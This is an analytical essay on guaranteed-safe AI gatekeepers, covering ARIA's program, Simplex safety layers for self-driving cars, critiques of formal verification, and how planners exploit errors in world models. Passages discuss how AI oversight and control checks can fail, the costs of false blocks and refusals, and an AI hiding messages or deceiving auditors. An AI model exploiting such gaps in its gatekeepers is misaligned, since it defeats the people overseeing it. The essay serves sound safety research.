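The effort that proofs require may matter less than it seems, because engineers can reuse them. The original seL4 proof took about 20 person-years, or about one working week per vehicle if 1,000 vehicles share it. Retraining a network inside a verified envelope requires no new proof. Conservatism, however, reduces every vehicle's performance for as long as it operates, and reusing the proof on more vehicles doesn't reduce a 12 percent loss.

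Even so, that loss may be acceptable where nobody would permit an unverified system. Dalrymple wanted the first applications to be in fields where unreliability was keeping AI out. If an unconstrained AI could cut an electricity grid's costs by 10 percent, a safeguarded one at 0.88 of full performance would cut them by 8.8 percent. If the regulator allows only the safeguarded system, the grid operator must choose between that saving and no saving from AI.

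Ammann argues in the 2026 plan that society already forgoes useful applications of AI because people lack grounds to trust them. This is plausible, but it is a funder's case for its own program and does not measure the lost value. According to ARIA's program page, the team that studied pharmaceutical supply chains is now working with industrial partners to build and test systems that could reduce costs and deliver more drugs on time. This work shows commercial interest, but it does not yet show that a safeguarded system can compete.

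Where customers can legally buy either kind of system, they may choose the more capable one. ARIA acknowledged this in a later version of the 2024 plan, writing that a system's safety does not matter unless people accept the system as a substitute for less safe alternatives. Dalrymple wanted to answer the objection with evidence from a safeguarded system in regular use at an organisation. ARIA has since shifted its focus to cybersecurity, so its program is less likely to provide that evidence.

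The problem is greatest for general assistants. A car's fallback can slow the car and let it continue the journey later, but an assistant often has no simple fallback except refusal. If a refusal delivers nothing, r is zero and the system loses the full share f. Policy enforcement has reduced task completion in tests of language-model agents.

False alarms also accumulate over a long task. The first stage of Anthropic's auto mode would block 8.5 percent of harmless actions. If an agent needs 50 actions and the errors are independent, it has about a 1 percent chance of finishing without a false block. With both stages, the false-block rate falls to 0.4 percent and the chance of finishing without one rises to 82 percent. A blocked agent can often find another way to do the task, so these figures overstate how many tasks fail. But they help explain why Anthropic accepts the second stage's higher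 miss rate.

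## Does a gatekeeper remove the unverified core or move it?

Operators have little reason to accept a gatekeeper that reduces performance unless it makes their systems safer. Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintained a widely used software-testing library, doubts that guaranteed-safe AI solves the underlying problem. In his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, he tells its supporters that "you've just moved it around a bit". A verifier may prove that an AI is safe in a world model, but someone then has to show that the model matches the world.

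### The relocation argument

This objection matters most to anyone who expects a gatekeeper to be as strong as the envelopes in defense programs. It can be set out in four premises:

1. An envelope claim is strong because its proof needs no knowledge of the learned component.
2. The proof does need known dynamics, a measurable safety condition, trusted sensing and a fallback.
3. For an open-ended AI, the dynamics, the safety condition and the sensing have to come from large, partly learned models.
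4. Nobody has verified those models against the world.

The conclusion is that the unverified core has moved from the AI into the models that the gatekeeper relies on.

The first premise is correct, but some envelopes need much less than the second assumes. A daily spending limit, for example, needs only an accurate running total and control over every way to pay. Most of the argument doesn't apply to a gatekeeper whose safety condition concerns only data inside a computer. The full list of requirements applies when safety depends on events outside the computer, such as a crash, a blackout or an infection.

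In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, Andrew Dickson gives an example of how much those outside events can matter. Engineers used a formal verification tool to show that bugs would not make the onboard software of NASA's Perseverance lander fail. The proof did not cover the landing itself. Dickson cites figures suggesting that about half of all Mars missions have failed and that software accounts for about 20 percent of the risk. Eliminating every software failure would therefore lower the failure rate only from about 50 percent to about 40 percent.

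The last premise is true of every physical model, including a model of a car's brakes, because no proof can show that a formula describes a real brake. The argument therefore depends on a difference in degree. Nobody can test a model of human behaviour nearly as thoroughly as engineers can test brakes.

### When a monitor needs a network to see

This problem already arises in vehicle sensing. If a neural network measures the distance to an obstacle, a monitor that uses the measurement depends on the network being right. The taxiing aircraft in DARPA's Assured Autonomy program avoided this by using GPS to check the aircraft's distance from the centreline. But GPS can't detect a truck parked on the taxiway.

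*Synergistic Simplex* (Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues, 2026) describes Perception Simplex, a design that adds a separate safety layer to a car's learned driving system. The safety layer detects obstacles without a neural network. It uses lidar, which measures distances with laser pulses, and a conventional algorithm that groups the measured points into objects. If the driving system misses an obstacle that the safety layer has found, the safety layer stops the car.

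The algorithm is certain to detect an obstacle of height y at distance x if

y ≥ kx + b,

where k and b depend on the sensor and the algorithm. A distant obstacle has to be taller, so the guarantee leads to a speed limit. Suppose k is 0.02 and b is 0.1 metres. The algorithm is then certain to detect an obstacle 0.6 metres high from 25 metres away. If the lidar scans twice a second, the car may travel for another half second before the next scan. With brakes that achieve 8 metres per second squared, its speed v must satisfy

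v/2 + v²/16 ≤ 25,

which gives a limit of 16.4 metres per second. For an obstacle 0.3 metres high, the guaranteed distance falls to 10 metres and the limit to 9.3 metres per second. Someone has to decide how small an obstacle the car must be able to avoid.

This safety layer detects objects but cannot determine what they are or which lane they occupy. Its only response is to stop the car completely, so it also stops for harmless objects beside the car's path.

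Synergistic Simplex reduces these unnecessary stops by giving the safety layer the lane boundaries that a neural network has detected. The car brakes for an obstacle in its own lane, only releases the throttle for one in an adjacent lane, and ignores anything further away. The safety layer can also tell the planner where an obstacle is and let it propose a new route before the car brakes. This second change requires no trust in the planner, because the safety layer checks the new route.

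Bansal and colleagues tested the use of lane boundaries in a driving simulator, running each combination of design and scenario ten times. They made the driving network miss a stationary obstacle by replaying commands it had given on an empty road.

| Scenario and result | Network alone | Perception Simplex | Synergistic Simplex |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obstacle in the car's lane: runs with a collision | 10 | 0 | 0 |
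| Obstacle in the car's lane: routes completed | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Obstacle in the next lane: runs with a collision | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Obstacle in the next lane: routes completed | 10 | 1 | 7 |

Both safety layers prevented every collision. Neither car completed a route with an obstacle in its own lane, because the test ended when the car stopped. In a separate test, a different planner, given the obstacle's location, completed 29 of 39 runs because it sometimes changed lanes early enough. The simulator tests used clear weather and no traffic, and the safety proof assumes working sensors and stationary obstacles.

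Bansal and colleagues prove that the safety layer can use lane boundaries without losing the guarantee of Perception Simplex if lane detection and obstacle detection do not depend on each other's outputs. They forbid the safety layer from using any learned output that the obstacle network depends on, because one fault could then disable both the layer and the network. But the guarantee covers only cases where obstacle detection alone fails, so the theorem doesn't cover a faulty lane detector, which they compare to faulty brakes.

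Their formulas show the cost of trusting the lane detector. Let f₁ be the probability that a lane fault leads directly to an unsafe action, f₂ the probability that a missed obstacle does, and f₃ the probability that a lane fault also misleads the safety layer. If both networks fail at once, the probabilities of an unsafe action are:

- f₁ + f₂ − f₁f₂ without a safety layer;
- f₁ with Perception Simplex;
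- f₁ + f₂f₃ − f₁f₂f₃ with Synergistic Simplex.

If f₁ is 0.2, f₂ is 0.9 and f₃ is 0.5, these probabilities are 92, 20 and 56 percent. A lane fault might make an obstacle straight ahead appear to be in the next lane. Perception Simplex would still brake, while Synergistic Simplex would only release the throttle.

Such double failures may also be more common than you might expect from the word "independent". The theorem requires only that neither detector uses the other's output. In the simulator tests, both relied on the same camera and lidar, so glare or fog could confuse both at once.

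Synergistic Simplex thus deliberately moves a small part of the unverified core into its safety layer. It completed six more routes out of ten in the second scenario, but its safety layer now depends on a neural network. Perception Simplex avoids that dependence because it can detect solid objects from the laser light they reflect. No comparably simple measurement exists for a rule that applies only to pedestrians.

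### Does the world model have to be exact?

Dickson argues that the physical world is too complex for strong guarantees about the most serious AI risks. One of his examples is a DNA synthesiser that must not produce a harmful virus. He says that precisely predicting a new virus's effects would require simulating the roughly 36 trillion cells of a human body over several years. A leading simulation in 2022 covered 20 minutes in the life of one minimal cell. The simulation would also need data about the body's initial state. Dickson cites a project that mapped about a millionth of a human brain and produced 1.4 petabytes of data.

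Ammann, who co-wrote the 2024 paper on guaranteed-safe AI, answers Dickson and Hatfield-Dodds in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*. She argues that a world model can be accurate without being exact. For example, if the specification requires only that a temperature stay below 50 degrees, the model can predict that it will without predicting the exact temperature.

The property she wants is *sound overapproximation*, which means that the model allows everything that can really happen, and possibly more. For every state s and action a,

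real outcomes(s, a) ⊆ modelled outcomes(s, a).

If no run in such a model is unsafe, no real run is unsafe either. The starting conditions can be ranges instead of exact values, which answers much of Dickson's point about missing data.

Ammann also points out that simple models can work surprisingly well. Google DeepMind trained a table-tennis robot in a simulation that represented the soft rubber of the bat with three extra springs, and the robot could beat most people. But the approximation has no certified error bound, as Ammann acknowledges, so the robot's success is not evidence that simple models are sound.

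Ammann proposes checking whether the virus could enter a human cell. A program would compare each of the virus's proteins with each protein on the surface of human cells and reject the virus if any pair might let it in. This is a far smaller problem than simulating a body, although she says it is still too hard for current technology. The rule would also reject some useful gene therapies.

Her check would be sound only for infection by a virus. Dickson mentions that someone could instead use the gene-editing tool CRISPR to insert a harmful sequence directly into a cell. The check could approve that sequence because it encodes no protein that helps a virus enter a cell. A model that leaves out one route to harm can be unsound even if its biology is otherwise correct.

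Steve Omohundro, another co-author of the 2024 paper, describes a simpler gatekeeper in a comment on Ammann's reply. A biosafety board would keep a list of permitted sequences, and the machine would refuse everything else. The machine would need no model of disease, so it could be small enough to analyse completely. The unverified part would be the board's judgement about each sequence, and researchers would have to wait for approval before using a new sequence. Omohundro says that he and the physicist Max Tegmark never meant a machine to determine which DNA is safe. But one example in the 2024 paper is an AI that verifies whether a sequence's risk stays below a set bound, which is much closer to what Dickson criticises.

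### Explicit assumptions

Dalrymple and colleagues anticipate the objection that the world is too complex to model. They reply that a dangerous AI would need to predict the world well enough to carry out complicated plans, so sufficiently accurate models must be possible. This doesn't quite follow, because a gatekeeper's model has to be right about every plan it might approve, while the AI needs only one plan that works. A good model hidden in the AI's weights also doesn't help people who need to inspect it.

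Their better reply is that every approach to AI safety depends on beliefs about the world that could be wrong, and a world model at least makes them explicit. A company that relies on tests, for example, assumes that the tests resemble real use. With an explicit model, a regulator can ask what justifies the assumption that a car's brakes can slow it at 8 metres per second squared, and reject the safety case if the answer is poor.

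This benefit depends on how people build the model. The assumptions in a large learned simulator are as hard to find as those in any other large network. Dalrymple and colleagues doubt that anyone can build a model of human behaviour that is both interpretable and highly accurate, and say that such a model would itself be an artificial general intelligence. A gatekeeper that needed one would contain a system about as hard to verify as the AI it supervises. The gatekeeper can instead account for many possible human behaviours, but it then blocks more harmless actions.

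Some specifications would require more than the laws of physics. Dalrymple and colleagues note, for example, that whether a molecule is toxic depends on facts about human cells, which people have to learn from observations.

Ammann thinks the approach suits fields with well-understood science and no chaotic dynamics, such as electricity grids and supply chains. She does not consider it promising for chatbots, because natural language is too open-ended for a formal definition of safety.

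In a comment on Ammann's reply, Hatfield-Dodds objects that advocates discuss closed, well-understood fields when they argue that guarantees are feasible, but advanced AI in general when they argue that guarantees are important. This is a serious problem for the more ambitious claims, because a proof about a grid controller doesn't make a general assistant safe. Ammann answers that many narrow applications could together cover a wide range of uses, and that securing power, water and software would limit the damage a dangerous AI could do. That is a good reason to build such systems, but her reply gives no estimate of how much of AI's useful work they could cover.

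Hatfield-Dodds is less convincing when he says that monitoring for anomalies would be pointless if the guarantee were real. The guarantee depends on the model being right, and a monitor can sometimes detect that the model is wrong.

### Errors that a planner selects

Under Dalrymple and colleagues' bound of (1 − ε)ⁿ for n steps, even a small probability ε of model error at each step adds up. If ε is 1 in 10,000, the guaranteed probability of safety is

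0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.905

over 1,000 steps and

0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.368

over 10,000. To guarantee a probability of 99.9 percent over 10,000 steps, ε would have to be about 1 in 10 million.

Ammann thinks the short guarantees of a design like Black-Box Simplex are enough. Fresh measurements keep prediction errors from building up, but every new decision is another chance for the model to be wrong.

The formula also assumes that the chance of an error stays below ε whatever has happened before. If engineers know only that each step, considered separately, has an error probability of 1 in 10,000, errors might be linked in unfavourable ways, and the safe bound is 1 − nε. This bound is 90 percent for 1,000 steps and zero for 10,000, so it provides no guarantee for the longer run.

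A capable planner creates a bigger problem because it chooses which situations the model has to describe. For example, an AI might look for the cheapest way to supply a city with electricity, using a model that overstates how much power one line can carry before it overheats. Plans that overload this line look cheap because they appear to use spare capacity. The AI can prefer these plans without knowing about the error or wanting to cause harm.

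Suppose the model wrongly approves 1 in 10,000 plans, and those plans look cheaper than all the others. If the planner compares N randomly generated plans and chooses the cheapest, it chooses an unsafe one with probability

1 − 0.9999ᴺ.

| Plans compared | Chance that the chosen plan is unsafe |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01% |
| 100 | 1% |
| 1,000 | 9.5% |
| 10,000 | 63% |
| 100,000 | 99.995% |

Comparing 10,000 plans for a single decision is therefore as risky as taking 10,000 steps with random errors. A better planner makes the system less safe, even though the model and the verifier haven't changed. The example is deliberately unfavourable, since many modelling errors make a plan look worse or don't affect its cost. But engineers can't assume that the errors a planner finds will be as rare as errors in typical situations.

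Dalrymple and colleagues describe the same effect for specifications. A proxy for harm may match people's judgements in normal situations but fail once an AI optimises for it, so they warn that a strong planner may need a highly accurate specification. The same applies to the world model, because the planner searches for plans that satisfy both. Omohundro argues for formal proofs because he thinks powerful AIs will probably find and exploit every vulnerability. If he is right, they will also find the errors in the world model that the proofs depend on.

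A sound overapproximation would solve the problem, because it contains no wrongly approved plans for the search to find. The model must never cause an unsafe plan to be approved anywhere the planner can search, so average accuracy is not enough, and random tests are bad at showing that the model meets this requirement. Ammann limits her proposal to AIs that cannot discover and exploit new physical principles by computation alone. With an AI that can, a model that agrees with all known science could still be unsound.

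She also suggests requiring the AI to prove that its answer is correct and that no other answer is. The AI could then only give that answer or decline, which would keep it from hiding a message or a harmful effect in its choice between acceptable answers. This doesn't help if the only answer that meets the task's requirements is itself the error. In the faulty grid model, the cheapest plan may be unique and still overload the line.

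A margin can help more. If engineers know that each line can carry at least 90 percent of its modelled limit, they can lower all the limits by 10 percent. No approved plan can then overload a line, however hard the planner searches, but the grid loses some capacity. Temperature sensors on the lines add protection because a line takes time to overheat, and the operator can reduce the load in that time. Such monitoring doesn't help when an action is irreversible and its harm is the first sign of the error.

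### When moving the core is progress

The relocation argument is right about gatekeepers that have to predict events in the physical or social world, since they still depend on something unverified. They can still be useful, because the new unverified part may be smaller than the AI, change less often or be easier for people to audit.

In her 2026 plan for ARIA, Ammann largely accepts that the unverified core moves. She writes that as verification grows, the trusted base "concentrates into the specs and surrounding assumptions", which people then need to audit carefully. The program is funding tools that look for hidden assumptions and produce unexpected cases for reviewers to consider. A commenter on her earlier reply, who works on guaranteed-safe AI, similarly argues that proofs about the separate parts confine the remaining errors to the gap between the model and the world or between the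 specification and what people want.

How much this helps varies widely:

| Gatekeeper | What remains unverified | How often it changes | How people can audit it |
|---|---|---|---|
| DNA synthesiser with a list of permitted sequences | the board's judgement of each sequence | when the board edits the list | review each entry |
| Perception Simplex | lidar, brakes and choice of smallest obstacle | when the hardware or its condition changes | measure them |
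| Synergistic Simplex | the same, and the lane network | also when the network is retrained | measure the hardware, test the network |
| Electricity grid controller | line limits, equipment and range of demand | as the grid and its use change | measure equipment, compare with records |
| General assistant with a learned world model | a model of people and society | continually | mostly by sampling |

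The comparison between the rules of chess and the skill of playing it fits the grid controller better than the general assistant. Electrical circuits follow known laws, and engineers can measure the equipment and treat demand as a range, although an extreme heatwave could push demand above that range. A general assistant needs a model of how people will respond to what it writes, and nobody has a short list of rules for that.

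People have time to find the errors in a model that changes slowly. Dalrymple and colleagues expect developers to reuse world models and specifications for new AI systems, which would let one careful audit serve many systems. But reuse also spreads mistakes. If 50 grid operators use the same faulty model, their planners may all overload the same kind of line.

The world model may not change slowly either. Zheng and colleagues recommend updating the contracts between learned and conventional software as the network, its training data and its operating conditions change. If a network supplies the objects and positions in a world model, retraining the network can change the world model's errors even when nobody edits the rules. The gatekeeper then loses part of an envelope's main advantage, which is that a new network needs no new safety argument.

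Auditing also becomes harder as AI writes more of the models. Ammann warns against fully automating this work because the AI's mistakes or deliberate deception could enter the world model. She wants AI to suggest parts of a model and find counterexamples while people remain able to review the result. ARIA hopes new tools will let a small team audit the work of a much larger group of AI agents, but its plan lists this as a goal, not as something existing tools can do.

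Zheng and colleagues' agenda combines testing, verification and runtime assurance. They want engineers to treat world models as boundaries for assurance, not as unquestionable descriptions of reality. For a car, a verifier might prove that the controller is safe if the brakes achieve at least 8 metres per second squared. Testers then know which number to measure. If they find a wet road on which the brakes achieve only 4, engineers change the model and repeat the proof. While the car drives, a monitor checks the assumption, and a Simplex switch can hand control to a verified fallback.

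This process can improve a model, but it can't turn measurements into a proof. Zheng and colleagues list the accuracy of such abstractions, and the problem of combining different kinds of evidence, among the open research challenges. A strong planner also affects where testers should look. Randomly chosen grid plans would probably miss the one overstated line, whereas the planner's cheapest plans would lead testers to it. Before deployment, testers can run the planner against the model and check its highest-ranked plans against a more detailed simulation or the real equipment.
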